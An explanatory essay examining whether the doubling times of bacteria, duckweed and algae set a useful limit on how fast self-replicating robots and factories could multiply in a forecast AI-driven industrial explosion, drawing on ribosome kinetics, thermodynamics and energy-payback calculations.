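# Do biological doubling times limit how fast robots could multiply?

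## The claim that biology sets the speed limit, and how to test it

An industrial explosion is a rapid acceleration of physical production that could follow once machines can make more machines without human labour. Robots would build factories, the factories would make more robots, and both would grow exponentially until materials, energy or space ran short. Nobody has measured how fast such a system doubles, because nobody has built one. Forecasts of a robot-driven economy have used the measured doubling times of organisms, which are the only things that now copy themselves without human help.

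Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out the argument in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation labelled a rough note and published for feedback. They divided the explosion into three stages. AI systems first direct human workers, then robots replace the workers, and finally very small machines build things from the atomic scale up, which Forethought's later interview *When will AI transform the physical world?* calls "atomically precise manufacturing". Davidson and Hadshar guessed at a doubling time of about a year for robots built with today's physical technology. They turned to biology to estimate the fastest speed that any technology could allow.

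Davidson and Hadshar argued that growth useful to people needs replicators that can make other machines, which make others in turn, until the chain covers everything in a modern economy. They imagined two ways to manage this. The replicators could have something like instincts, which at the right moment make them stop copying themselves and start building other machines, or they could take instructions from AI systems. Davidson and Hadshar rejected bacteria, which can double within hours, as probably too simple for the comparison. They chose animals with brains instead, because a brain may allow sophisticated behaviour in response to the senses. Fruit flies can double in days in the best conditions, and rats, their more cautious example, in about six weeks. They concluded that "days or weeks" was a reasonable upper bound on how fast robot doublings could become. This limit mattered to their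 forecast because extrapolating the fall in robot costs would otherwise have led to doubling times of less than a day.

### The objection, and what Davidson conceded

Under the forum version of the note, a commenter whom others called Thomas wrote that he had expected to read "lower bound" at this point. He asked why evolution would have found the best possible doubling time, and compared the argument to treating a cheetah's speed or a blue whale's size as the limit for robots. Living things show that a certain speed is possible, and a superintelligent designer could probably improve on it.

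Davidson agreed that he had been wrong to call the figure an upper bound, because engineers might one day design something that doubles faster than a fruit fly and can also rebuild a whole economy. He also rejected "lower bound", because flies may lack the physical and especially the cognitive abilities to rebuild an industrial economy, however fast they double. He settled on calling the figure an estimate of the top speed that could be too high or too low. This is a much weaker claim, since an estimate with errors of unknown size in both directions rules out very little.

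The cheetah is a useful comparison because biologists have worked out what limits its speed. Imperial News reported on a model in which an animal's running speed is limited by how fast its muscles contract and how far they can shorten. Which limit an animal reaches first depends on its size. The two limits coincide at a body mass of around 50 kg, about that of a cheetah, and animals of this size are the fastest, at up to 65 miles per hour. Cars have no muscles, so the cheetah's record places no limit on them. Similarly, to tell whether a biological doubling time limits robots, we need to know which part of the organism sets it and whether robots have that part too.

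### Two readings of "bound"

Some of the disagreement comes from the wording. A faster system has a shorter doubling time, so an upper bound on speed is a lower bound on doubling time, and confusing the two reverses the claim. Suppose flies double in exactly two days. That figure can be used to support two nearly opposite claims. If biology sets a speed limit, no machine can ever double in less than two days. If biology supplies an existence proof, a doubling time of two days is achievable, so the shortest possible doubling time is two days or less.

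Davidson and Hadshar described the flies as a proof of concept that replicators with brains can double in days, and a few sentences later they offered days or weeks as the upper bound.

The speed-limit reading needs two premises. One is that evolution has come close to the physical optimum for doubling time, which is hard to believe in general. Natural selection favours organisms that leave descendants despite predators, disease and food shortages. An organism that uses material to escape predators or survive a lean season has less left for growth, but it may still leave more descendants. In a footnote on whether robots could outdo human manual workers, Davidson and Hadshar themselves described evolution as a blind search and thought it would be surprising if it had reached the physical limits of bodily ability. The same doubt seems to apply to doubling time.

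The other premise is that the machines face the same task as the organism, under the same restrictions. If a machine can use materials, temperatures or sources of power that no animal can, even a perfectly optimised animal's doubling time would be little guide to the machine's. The machine could be slower than the animal if its task is harder, or faster if its task is easier.

The existence proof is the safer argument because it does not assume that evolution is optimal. It does require the organism to do what the machines must do, and it becomes weaker the more their tasks differ. Fruit flies show that small things with brains can make more of themselves in a matter of days, given suitable food, but not that anything can mine ore, smelt it and assemble a lathe at that pace. An AI system also could not direct a population of flies to try, since, as Davidson and Hadshar pointed out in another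 footnote, a fly's brain cannot read and execute code the way a computer chip runs a program.

Even a sound existence proof shows only that something is possible. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Damon Binder, a physicist by training who has written a series on the physical limits of an industrial explosion. The person who cross-posted the interview to another forum thought Binder's analyses showed that such an explosion was possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it was. Similarly, the speed at which flies reproduce doesn't show whether anyone would build, or want to build, the fastest machine that physics allows.

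### Doubling time, growth rate, generation time and closure

We can compare organisms with factories by their doubling time, which is how long a growing population or stock takes to become twice as large. The doubling time equals 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate, which is the continuous rate of exponential growth, so a stock that grows at 0.1 per day doubles in about seven days.

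The generation time is the average age of a parent when its offspring are produced, and it can be much longer than the doubling time. Suppose a machine spends eight weeks making 16 copies of itself, delivers them all together and then wears out. The stock grows 16-fold every eight weeks, or four doublings, so the doubling time is two weeks and the growth rate is about 0.35 per week, while the generation time is eight weeks. If each machine made only two copies before it wore out, the doubling time would also be eight weeks. Working out how fast a creature's numbers grow therefore requires knowing how many young it has as well as how long it takes to mature, which matters most for animals that lay many eggs.

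Closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that a self-replicating system supplies for itself. Such a system is a machine, a set of factories or an organism that can produce a working copy of itself, alone or together with others. The definition includes joint replication because, as Forethought stressed, a single robot probably could not copy itself. A more plausible replicator is an array of factories in which some make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and only the array as a whole can copy itself.

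Low closure can make growth look faster than it is. A workshop that makes 95 per cent of a robot by mass and buys the chips might double its robots every month for a while. In the long run, its robots can multiply only as fast as its suppliers' chip output grows. A doubling time that leaves out the chip factory measures how fast robots are assembled, not how fast an economy grows.

### How long a system needs to make its own mass

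There is a way to bound the speed of a replicator that does not go through evolution at all. Building anything takes energy, and a system can put only so much energy into building per day. Dividing one by the other gives a time:

T = e / p

Here T is the time the system needs to build its own mass, e is the energy needed to build one kilogram of the system, in joules per kilogram, and p is the power that each kilogram of the finished system provides for building, in watts per kilogram. For a power plant, p is the power it supplies. For an animal or a factory that runs on outside energy, p is the power it takes in and uses for construction.

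Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* (2026) gives a simple example. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to construct from raw materials and delivers 10 MJ a day, it returns the energy used to make it in ten days, which is called its energy payback time. An economy that runs on such panels cannot sustain a growth rate above one divided by the payback time, here 0.1 per day, even if everything else it needs takes no energy. The corresponding doubling time is about seven days. This is shorter than the payback time because new panels start supplying energy to build more panels as soon as they are in place. If new panels delivered nothing until the whole set had been duplicated, each doubling would take ten days.

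The energy needed to produce a kilogram of material, called its embodied energy, varies between materials. Binder uses figures of about 13 MJ for carbon steel and 76 MJ for aluminium. A factory that put 10 watts into construction for every kilogram it weighs (a round number chosen for illustration) would need about 15 days to make its own mass if it were all steel, and about 88 days if it were all aluminium. At 100 watts per kilogram, these times would fall to about a day and a half and nine days.

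Embodied energy can fall only so far, because thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for separating a metal from its ore, whatever the method. The best current processes for iron and aluminium use only about twice that minimum, so no future technology will make those two metals for a hundredth of today's energy. Power per kilogram and the number of kilograms a given job requires depend much more on design, so large gains seem more likely there.

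The same calculation explains part of the pattern that Davidson and Hadshar saw in nature, where small organisms copy themselves faster than large ones. They pointed to the ratio of surface to volume. Halving the side of a cube doubles its surface per kilogram, so if the cube feeds through its surface, p doubles and T halves. This geometry would apply to a machine as much as to a bacterium, which makes it a better reason to take biological speeds seriously than faith in evolution. But it restricts only compact bodies, and engineers could instead build thin sheets, which have plenty of surface per kilogram however wide they are.

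The calculation gives a limit for a particular design, but people easily apply such limits too broadly, as an exchange beneath the forum version of the note shows. One commenter cited energy payback times of one to four years for today's solar panels and inferred that a solar-powered factory must take at least a year to copy itself. Another replied that no law of physics fixes the payback time at a year, since duckweed, a small floating plant, also lives on sunlight and can double within a day or two. The first commenter had a fair point about the panels now on sale. The reply correctly used duckweed to show that a system can gather enough sunlight to double itself in days. It didn't claim that a factory could do the same, and the example wouldn't prove that, because duckweed doesn't make steel.

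The calculation gives only the shortest possible doubling time for a system with those values of e and p. The real doubling time may be far longer, because materials arrive late, a step in the process is slow, or the machinery that does the building has to be supplied too.

### Three questions for every case

Whether a given replicator is evidence about robots depends on what it is made from, what it can make, and what sets its speed.

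A system's feedstock is the material it takes in to build copies of itself, which can range from ready-made nutrients to raw rock. A fly larva eats sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made, and the fly's doubling time does not include the energy and time that went into making them. An industrial economy has to start with raw materials. According to Binder, miners process roughly 200 tonnes of rock to obtain one tonne of copper. Comparing the doubling time of a replicator that starts with rich food to that of one that starts with ore therefore requires counting the work that went into making the food.

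What a system can make matters because nearly all organisms make only themselves and a limited range of substances. Davidson and Hadshar passed over bacteria because they required replicators that could eventually produce every machine in a modern economy. Their use of brains as a stand-in for this ability is open to question, because rats have brains but are no closer than bacteria to producing an electric motor.

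Possible limits on speed include the energy required, the supply of feedstock, the slowest step in construction and the delay before a new copy starts to work. An economy's growth also depends on the share of output it reinvests. Davidson acknowledged in the discussion that his estimates assumed all output would be reinvested, whereas people today reinvest about 20 per cent and consume the rest. If that continued, he wrote, each doubling would take five times as long. The machines' owners could change this limit by choosing to reinvest more. Machines need not share a fly's biological limits, such as the time a larva takes to become an adult. But anything that builds with iron from ore, alive or not, needs the energy to extract it.

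## Bacteria: the fastest living replicators

Bacteria reproduce by growing and then splitting in two. Microbiologists call the time from one split to the next the generation time, which is practically the same as the doubling time when nearly every cell in the population goes on to divide. Mehta and Kondev (2025), in *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*, give a time of 20 minutes for *Escherichia coli*, a much-studied gut bacterium, in a rich medium, which is a broth that supplies amino acids and other ready-made ingredients of a cell.

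*Vibrio natriegens*, a harmless bacterium from salt-marsh mud, doubles in only about half that time. Maida, Bosi and colleagues (2013), in *Draft Genome Sequence of the Fast-Growing Bacterium Vibrio natriegens Strain DSMZ 759*, credit Eagon with first reporting its speed in 1962, when he gave a generation time of 9.8 minutes. *High-cell-density fed-batch cultivations of Vibrio natriegens* gives 9.4 minutes, or a growth rate of 4.43 per hour, and adds that the bacterium needs sodium, magnesium and potassium to grow so fast. It also needs a rich broth, a temperature of 37 °C and neutral pH, according to *High-cell-density cultivation of Vibrio natriegens in a low-chloride chemically defined medium*. Even then the pace does not last, and *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality* notes that the reports of doubling in under ten minutes cover short periods of cultivation.

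### Ribosomes have to make ribosomes

Ribosomes are the molecular machines that join amino acids into proteins. They make all of a bacterium's proteins, including the protein parts of new ribosomes. In *E. coli*, the ribosome's 55 proteins contain about 7,400 amino acids, and a ribosome joins about 21 amino acids a second (Széliová, Müller and Zanghellini, 2024, *Costs of ribosomal RNA stabilization affect ribosome composition at maximum growth rate*). A ribosome therefore needs about 350 seconds, or roughly six minutes, to make the protein for another ribosome.

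Better food cannot remove this limit. Even in a cell made only of ribosomes, with all the amino acids and energy it can use, each ribosome must make a full set of proteins for a new one. If the new ribosomes then start work together, the number of ribosomes doubles every six minutes. A real cell might divide faster than this for a short time, but each division would leave it with fewer ribosomes and slow its growth.

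The strict floor is slightly lower, because a cell has thousands of ribosomes that can share the work. One ribosome finishes a ribosomal protein of average length in about six seconds, so complete new ribosomes can appear and start working throughout the six minutes. *Gene expression in growing cells* describes the process with a simple equation:

dR/dt = kΦR

Here R is the number of ribosomes, k is the rate at which one ribosome can make the protein for others (one per six minutes), and Φ is the share of ribosomes making ribosomal protein. If all of them did so (Φ = 1), their number would grow at a rate of one-sixth per minute and double in 0.693 × 6, or about four, minutes.

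The equation also shows how far real cells are from the floor. A doubling time of 20 minutes corresponds to a Φ of about one-fifth. Széliová and colleagues report that 15 to 20 per cent of the ribosomes in *E. coli* are inactive. The rest spend most of their time making non-ribosomal proteins, such as those that bring in and process food. With better nutrients, the cell grows faster and ribosomes make up a larger share of its protein. *V. natriegens* would need a Φ of a little over two-fifths if its ribosomes are as large and as fast as those of *E. coli*. Consistent with this, *Is faster always better?* reports that it has at least 13 copies of the gene cluster for ribosomal RNA, compared with seven in *E. coli*.

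There are other delays. Ribosomes in *E. coli* reach their top speed of about 20 amino acids a second only when amino acids and energy carriers are plentiful, according to *An optimal regulation of fluxes dictates microbial growth*. About two-thirds of a ribosome is RNA, which the six-minute sum leaves out, and the cell breaks down about a tenth of this RNA even at its maximum growth rate. *Ribosome self-assembly leads to overlapping reproduction cycles and increases growth rate* (2018) estimates that assembling a ribosome from its parts takes about six minutes in cells that double every 21 minutes. This does not add six minutes to each doubling, because existing ribosomes start making the next batch of proteins while the last batch is still being assembled.

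DNA may limit bacterial growth, as well as protein production, which most biologists regard as the main limit. *Genome concentration limits cell growth and modulates proteome composition in Escherichia coli* argues that a cell can have too little DNA for its size, which would slow its growth however many ribosomes it had.

### Copying DNA in overlapping rounds

*E. coli* divides every 20 minutes but takes about 38 minutes to copy its DNA. Its chromosome is a ring of about 4.6 million base pairs, the units of the genetic code. *Statistical physics of self-replication* (England, 2013) mentions that the enzyme that copies DNA handles about 1,000 base pairs a second. At that speed, one enzyme would need about 77 minutes to copy the whole ring. The cell uses two, which start at the same point and move in opposite directions, reducing the time to about 38 minutes.

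The cell solves this by starting a new round of copying before the last one has ended. A round that begins at minute 0 ends at about minute 38, but the cell begins another at minute 20, on the stretches of DNA already copied, and a third at minute 40. A round therefore finishes every 20 minutes, even though each takes about 38. When the cell divides, each daughter inherits a chromosome that is already being copied.

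A factory could likewise double in less time than its slowest construction step takes. A factory with a part that takes 40 days to cure could still double in 20 days if it could keep enough parts curing at once and its other machines were fast enough. Overlap helps less with the six-minute ribosome limit, because that limit comes from how fast a ribosome can make protein, and starting the next batch earlier does not make it join more amino acids per second.

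### How much faster physics would allow

England approached the question through the second law of thermodynamics. One bacterium in broth readily becomes two, but two bacteria practically never turn back into one bacterium and some broth. England showed that the more irreversible a process is, the more entropy it must produce, mostly by releasing heat. For a simple replicator his result is

Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

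where Δs is the entropy produced in making one copy, g is the rate at which a replicator copies itself, and δ is the rate at which a copy falls apart into exactly the ingredients it came from. Fast-copying, durable replicators must therefore release more heat per copy than slow or fragile ones.

To apply this to *E. coli*, England needed the probability that a whole cell would disintegrate within one division time. He estimated it from the roughly 1.6 billion bonds that hold the cell's proteins together, each of which would take about 600 years to break by itself in water. The resulting minimum was about 42 units of heat per bond, where one unit is the typical energy of thermal motion. Measurements of growing *E. coli* gave 220 units, less than six times the minimum. The factor depends on the model of disintegration, and it was less than three in the preprint, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*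 (England, 2012).

The sixfold ratio between the heat *E. coli* releases and the minimum does not limit it to growing six times faster, because the minimum rises only with the logarithm of the speed. By England's formula, a cell that divided every two minutes instead of every 20 would have a minimum only about a tenth higher, still far below the heat that *E. coli* already releases. England wrote that the second law might allow the bacterium to grow "dramatically faster" while releasing the same heat. He expected the slow reactions that growth depends on, including the work of the ribosomes, to be a far tighter limit. He told MIT News that *E. coli* was unlikely to evolve the most efficient possible growth rate, since copying itself is only one of the many things it has to do.

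Kolchinsky (2024) has since argued, in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, that the inequality does not relate growth to decay in the way people usually assume. Kolchinsky points out that the δ in the formula is the rate at which a cell turns back into its own food. If single cells did this at a steady rate, thermodynamics would require new cells to form from the food alone at least as fast as existing cells could produce them, and then they would not be replicators. Real bacteria die and leave waste behind, a separate process with no fixed relation to growth. Kolchinsky put the observed death rate, about five in 10,000 per generation, into the inequality. The minimum came to 7.6 units of heat for the whole cell, which is less than the heat released by splitting one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, and about 50 billion times less than England's estimate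 of the entropy actually produced.

The second law doesn't set a useful lower limit on doubling time under either England's account or Kolchinsky's. If England is right, the factor of six still allows much faster growth, and if Kolchinsky is right, the factor has little to do with how bacteria live and die.

Mehta and Kondev instead estimated how fast the necessary chemical reactions could run. They assumed that in the fastest possible replicator every molecule copies itself, and divided the number of bonds needed for each copy by the maximum reaction rate. For a molecule with the ribosome's 7,400 amino acids, the result depends heavily on the activation energy, the energy barrier each reaction must cross. A barrier of 0.4 electronvolts gives a minimum doubling time of about 10 seconds, and one of 0.5 electronvolts gives 480 seconds, which is close to what *V. natriegens* achieves. At 1 electronvolt,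 the minimum is more than 3,000 years. Mehta and Kondev acknowledged that an estimate this sensitive cannot give a precise limit. It does suggest that a somewhat better catalyst than the ribosome, if one is possible, could greatly reduce the minimum doubling time.

### Has evolution found the fastest cell?

*E. coli* and *V. natriegens* have similar core metabolisms and grow best at the same temperature, but *V. natriegens* doubles twice as fast. So *E. coli*'s doubling time is not the shortest possible for cells of its general kind.

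Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment shows what happens when bacteria spend decades under conditions that reward fast growth. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* describes the design. The experiment began in 1988 with 12 populations from a single strain of *E. coli*. Each day the researchers move 1 per cent of every population into fresh medium, where it can grow about 100-fold, or between six and seven doublings, before the next transfer. They also store samples every 500 generations, so they can put the ancestor and its descendants into the same flask in equal proportions. They measure fitness by comparing how much each grows over a daily cycle.

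*What is adaptation by natural selection?* recounts that the gains were large in the first 2,000 generations or so and then became much smaller. To test whether the bacteria were approaching a maximum, Wiser and colleagues fitted two curves to 50,000 generations of data. One curve levels off at a ceiling, while the other, a power law, keeps rising ever more slowly. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* reports that the power law fitted much better and, when given only the earlier data, accurately predicted the later gains. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* reports that the populations were still adapting after 61,500 generations.

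The ancestor was therefore not optimally adapted to Lenski's flasks, and its descendants' fitness had not visibly levelled off after tens of thousands of generations. Fitness may still have a limit, because a power law can fit the data well for a long time and eventually fail. The ribosome calculation implies that the power law would have to fail if the gains all came from faster doubling.

*The stagnation paradox* warns that higher fitness does not imply faster growth when a strain is alone in its flask, although people often summarise the experiment by saying that the bacteria grew about 70 per cent faster after 20,000 generations. A strain could, for example, outcompete another by resuming growth sooner after each transfer. When grown separately, the evolved populations yield fewer but larger cells than the ancestor. A final cell count doesn't measure growth speed either, so this evidence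 doesn't show how much the doubling time improved.

### What happens when engineers remove genes

Removing about half of one bacterium's genome made it double more slowly, although deleting genes that bacteria do not need for growth might be expected to speed them up. The J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States tried to find the smallest set of genes that could sustain a cell, starting from *Mycoplasma mycoides*. Its first synthetic cell, syn1.0, ran on a laboratory-made copy of the natural parent's genome and doubled in about 60 minutes. The researchers then removed 428 genes to make syn3.0, which takes about 180 minutes to double. *Trimming the genomic fat* says syn3.0 has a smaller genome than any independently replicating cell known in nature. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* gives its doubling time as two to three hours and adds that nobody could assign a specific function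 to 149 of the remaining genes.

The slowdown arose partly because cells need more than their essential genes to grow quickly. Besides the genes without which the cell dies, the researchers found many "quasi-essential" ones, whose loss leaves it alive but growing more slowly. They had to keep these to get a usable cell. *Bacterial genome reductions* reports that an *E. coli* strain that had lost 29.7 per cent of its genome also slowed, taking almost twice as long to double. A smaller cut of 6.8 per cent did not improve growth.

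These results count against the idea that a natural cell is a fast replicator slowed by useless parts. They are weaker evidence about the fastest cell that anyone could design, because the Venter Institute researchers were aiming for a small genome, not speed. They also worked by deleting genes from an organism whose functions they only partly understood. Genome size alone doesn't determine speed, since syn3.0 grows about five times faster than *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a natural bacterium that takes 16 hours to double.

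### Why selection often favours something other than speed

Bacteria rarely grow at full speed for long. If one *E. coli* cell doubled every 20 minutes for a day, its descendants would have a dry mass of about 1,400 tonnes, assuming 0.3 picograms per cell, the figure England used. Food runs out long before that, and the cells that survive the shortage start the next population.

Some of *E. coli*'s proteins look like preparation for such times. *From coarse to fine* measured which proteins the bacterium makes when its sugar supply is low. Only a small fraction of the proteins that increased were specific to using the food available. Half were enzymes of central metabolism or proteins related to flagella, the whip-like tails bacteria swim with, and many of the others were general-purpose transporters. The paper concludes that this strongly challenges the view that *E. coli* allocates its protein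 to maximise growth. Flagella don't help a cell grow in a well-stirred flask, but outside the laboratory they may take it to better food.

A faster ribosome would be of little use where energy is scarce. Mehta and Kondev distinguish cells limited by their own chemistry from cells limited by their energy supply. Some microbes that live by oxidising ammonia take between a day and several months to double, and bacteria in the deep-sea crust seem to take years. In such places selection can favour cells that waste less energy, because they can live on a supply that would starve faster ones.

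Evolution has favored speed in some respects. Széliová and colleagues cite a proposal by Reuveni and others that selection has strongly favored ribosomes that copy themselves quickly, which would explain why ribosomes contain many proteins of similar length. When Széliová and colleagues ignored the breakdown of RNA in their own model, the fastest-growing cell had ribosomes made only of RNA, which suggests that the protein in natural ribosomes is inefficient. When they included breakdown, a mixture of RNA and protein gave the fastest growth. If the proteins protected the RNA, the results also agreed qualitatively with experiments.

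Evolution has therefore come within a factor of about two of the optimum for cells that use ribosomes like those of *E. coli*, since the record doubling time is 9.4 minutes and the floor is four to six minutes. Nobody knows how much faster a chemical replicator could be if a designer replaced the ribosome.

### Bacteria and the three questions

The fastest-growing bacteria start from very rich feedstock. The broth in which *E. coli* doubles in 20 minutes supplies amino acids made by other organisms, so the cell only has to take them in and join them. In a medium without amino acids, the cell has to build them from a simpler food such as glucose. Its growth rate ranged from 0.4 to 2.1 per hour across the media that Széliová and colleagues studied, which means it doubled in about 20 to 100 minutes. Mehta and Kondev estimate that a cell needs about ten times as much energy per gram when it builds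 its own amino acids. Bacteria depend on other organisms even for simple food such as glucose, unless they live by photosynthesis or on mineral energy.

Bacteria are also limited in what they can make. Biotechnologists have engineered *V. natriegens* to produce proteins, biofuels and organic acids, and its fast growth can make production faster too. One strain made the amino acid alanine at 34 grams per litre per hour, about nine times the rate of a comparable *E. coli*. But these are all substances that enzymes can build from dissolved food. Bacteria could supply an economy with such chemicals, but someone else would have to build the vats they grow in.

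Bacteria multiply fast because they take in energy quickly, not because they need unusually little of it to build a cell. Mehta and Kondev cite a typical yield of a ten-thousandth of a gram of cell per joule, or about 10 MJ per kilogram of dry mass, which is not far from the 13 MJ per kilogram that Binder uses for carbon steel. To double every 20 minutes at that yield, a bacterium has to put nearly 6 kilowatts into growth for every kilogram of its dry mass, and its large surface area per kilogram helps it take in food that fast. A factory that could put the same power per kilogram into making steel from ore would take under half an hour to supply the energy needed for doubling.

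Energy would then no longer limit the factory. Its limit would be similar to the ribosome's, set by how long its machine tools, furnaces and chip plants take to produce their own replacements. The six-minute figure applies only to protein-making machinery. The equivalent time for a lathe depends on how quickly it can cut metal and how much cutting another lathe requires.

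## Duckweed and algae: growth from sunlight, air and water

Duckweeds are floating plants, between half a millimetre and two centimetres long, that often cover ponds and ditches. They live on sunlight, carbon dioxide and dissolved salts. Algae and cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic bacteria, live in much the same way. All of them resemble an industry more closely than bacteria in broth do, because they collect their own energy and make their own sugars and amino acids.

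### Measured doubling times

Ziegler, Adelmann and colleagues (2015), in *Relative in vitro growth rates of duckweeds (Lemnaceae)*, grew 39 clones from 13 species under the same laboratory conditions. The clones doubled in 1.34 to 4.54 days, and the fastest multiplied its mass almost 38-fold in a week. Growth rates could differ as much between clones of one species as between clones of different species, which the researchers attributed to each clone's adaptation to the place it came from. A clone of the tiny species *Wolffia microscopica* doubles slightly faster, in 29.3 hours (1.22 days).

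A few reports of duckweed doubling in under a day need careful interpretation. *DNA barcoding and biomass accumulation rates of native Iranian duckweed species* reports a highest growth rate of 0.784 per day by dry weight, a doubling time of about 21 hours, but only 0.472 per day by fresh weight, a doubling time of about a day and a half. Dry weight cannot grow faster than fresh weight for long, because the plants would soon contain no water, so the fresh-weight figure is the better guide to sustained growth.

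Duckweed multiplies quickly partly because it reproduces without maturing. Fourounjian, Slovin and Messing (2021), in *Flowering and Seed Production across the Lemnaceae*, explain that the plants rarely flower and instead stay in a juvenile state, budding continuously. *Lemna gibba Clones Show Differences in Phenotypic Responses to the Light Environment* reports that one frond (the leaf-like body of the plant) easily makes 10 to 15 daughters in its life of about a month, and that the daughters start budding while still attached to their mother. If a frond makes 12 daughters, evenly spaced over 30 days, and each starts budding immediately, the population doubles in about 1.7 days, even though a frond is on average 15 days old when its daughters appear.

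Photosynthetic microbes can be much faster. The shortest doubling time recorded for a cyanobacterium is 1.5 hours, which Ungerer, Lin and colleagues (2018) measured in *Synechococcus elongatus* UTEX 2973 in *Adjustments to Photosystem Stoichiometry and Electron Transfer Proteins*. An earlier report, *Synechococcus elongatus UTEX 2973, a fast growing cyanobacterial chassis for biosynthesis*, gave 1.9 hours for the same strain in weaker light. The marine alga *Picochlorum celeri* doubles in about two hours under the best conditions, according to *Picochlorum celeri as a model system for robust outdoor algal growth*. In *Growth parameter estimation and model simulation for three industrially relevant microalgae*, Barten, Chin‐On and colleagues measured a growth rate of 4.98 per day in another *Picochlorum* strain, or a doubling time of 3.3 hours. These organisms are exceptional. The most widely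 used cyanobacterium, *Synechocystis*, takes five to six hours even with extra carbon dioxide, and the review *Toward Sustainability* still lists slow growth among the main obstacles to using such microbes in industry.

The 1.5-hour doubling time also depends on artificial conditions. Ungerer and colleagues kept the culture at 42 °C and gave it gas containing 5 per cent carbon dioxide, more than 100 times the share in ordinary air. They lit it with 1,500 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, whereas sunlight at a sunny site averages roughly 400 over day and night. An open pond would lack most of these conditions unless someone built and powered equipment to provide them.

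The pace also drops once the culture thickens. UTEX 2973 grew exponentially only while the culture was thin, then added a steady 1.1 grams per litre per day, probably because the cells began to shade one another. At that rate, a litre that holds 1.1 grams of cells takes a day to double, long enough for 16 doublings at top speed. A growing share of the new mass was also glycogen, a store of carbon, which made up about a third of the dry weight by the second day. Glycogen does not absorb light, so that part of the added mass did not speed up further growth.

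### The energy sum for a duckweed mat

Sunlight limits how fast duckweed can double, and this limit can be calculated in the same way as the time a solar panel takes to generate the energy used to make it. If a square metre of mat receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight and stores 4 per cent of it as plant matter, it stores 8 watts. If the mat has a dry mass of 50 grams and each kilogram holds 18 MJ, it contains 0.9 MJ. At 8 watts, it gathers the energy for a second mat in 112,500 seconds, or about 1.3 days. If the new fronds drift onto open water and start catching light immediately, the doubling time is 0.693 times as long, or about 0.9 days.

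The 200-watt figure agrees with Binder's average for a sunny site. The other inputs are round numbers, but outdoor measurements of *P. celeri* provide a check on the efficiency. *Cas9 deletion of lutein biosynthesis in the marine alga Picochlorum celeri* reports an average yield of about 31 grams per square metre per day over four months in 2020, with several days above 40 grams. That average was the highest of any marine strain in a US Department of Energy testing programme. The best of the three algae that Barten and colleagues studied made 1.78 grams per mole of photons. In an optimistic case, an alga that sustained this yield under average sunlight would make about 60 grams per square metre per day.

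| Case | Dry matter per m² per day | Share of 200 W stored | Time to make 50 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-number illustration | 38 g | 4% | 1.3 days |
| *P. celeri* outdoors, four-month average | 31 g | 3.2% | 1.6 days |
| *P. celeri* outdoors, best days | over 40 g | over 4% | under 1.3 days |
| Best laboratory yield on light | about 60 g | about 6% | 0.8 days |

The percentages assume that the outdoor ponds also received 200 watts. If they received more, the alga was less efficient than the table shows, but the times in the last column stay the same because they depend only on how many grams grew. For the same reason, the assumed 18 MJ per kilogram doesn't affect the two outdoor times.

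The sourced values therefore change the estimated doubling time from 1.3 days to between 0.8 and 1.6 days. With the four-month average, the doubling time on open water would be about 1.1 days, slightly shorter than that of the fastest clone Ziegler and colleagues measured. The agreement is rough because duckweed may not photosynthesise as well as the best alga, but it suggests that the quickest duckweeds grow nearly as fast as sunlight would allow for a mat of that weight.

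How fast the mat can double depends as much on its mass per square metre as on its efficiency. At the same 4 per cent efficiency, a layer of cells with a dry mass of 5 grams per square metre, a tenth of the mat's, would take about three hours to gather the energy to double its mass. Thin cultures of algae can therefore double in hours without converting light into plant matter any more efficiently than duckweed.

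Duckweed also needs open water to keep growing exponentially. One square metre of the fastest clone could in principle cover a square kilometre of lake in 20 doublings, or about 27 days. After that, new fronds would pile up on old ones and compete for the same light, so the mat would gain at most a fixed mass per day. An industry that runs on sunlight would also stop growing exponentially once it had covered the land available to it, however fast it had grown before.

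### Three tiers of feedstock

Duckweed came up again in the comments on the forum version of Davidson and Hadshar's note, in an exchange about why organisms replicate so quickly. The commenter lorentz manifold argued that most organisms have an unfair advantage because their food already contains amino acids and other half-finished parts. A machine would have the equivalent advantage if an ancient civilisation had left usable components lying everywhere. The commenter estimated that building an organism this way takes about 1 MJ per kilogram, compared with about 100 MJ per kilogram for industrial equipment, which has to be made from ore. Tiny machines could copy themselves very quickly by consuming living matter, but would slow down once it ran out and they had to use minerals.

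Davidson replied that plants such as duckweed make their own food and can still replicate in hours or days. The commenter said "hours" was a stretch, citing doubling times of 1.34 to 4.54 days, and argued that duckweed is unusually simple. It has no trunk or branches to build, and nearly all its cells either photosynthesise or absorb nutrients. Animals get ready-made materials from food but spend much of their energy on things other than growth. Comparing the two would therefore hide the effect of the feedstock, which the commenter still thought changed the energy needed for growth by a factor of about ten.

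The commenter then divided feedstocks into three tiers:

- Living or recently living matter, which comes partly assembled and can supply energy as well as material.
- Gases and liquids, which supply mainly carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and hydrogen. Molecules can pick these elements out of air or water one at a time, with no need to crush or melt anything.
- Solids such as rock, from which a system has to separate the elements it wants.

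Duckweed belongs to the second tier. It gets its nitrogen from dissolved compounds, which growers must supply for high yields, as Barten and colleagues did with nitrate and urea. Today's industry depends mostly on the third tier.

The first tier would not last long. By the commenter's estimates, all living matter weighs about a trillion tonnes, and everything people have built weighs 1.1 trillion. So an industry that heavy would not quite double its mass even if it turned every living thing on Earth into machines.

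Davidson's example refutes the strong form of the argument, that fast replication requires ready-made food. Cyanobacteria are a better counterexample than duckweed. Ungerer and colleagues note that one strain, UTEX 2973, grows about as fast as yeast, which lives on sugar. The evidence from bacteria fits the weaker form, that ready-made food makes replication faster. The fastest bacterium in rich broth doubles in 9.4 minutes, nearly ten times faster than the fastest cyanobacterium. The two differ in several ways besides feedstock, but a tenfold effect from feedstock is plausible.

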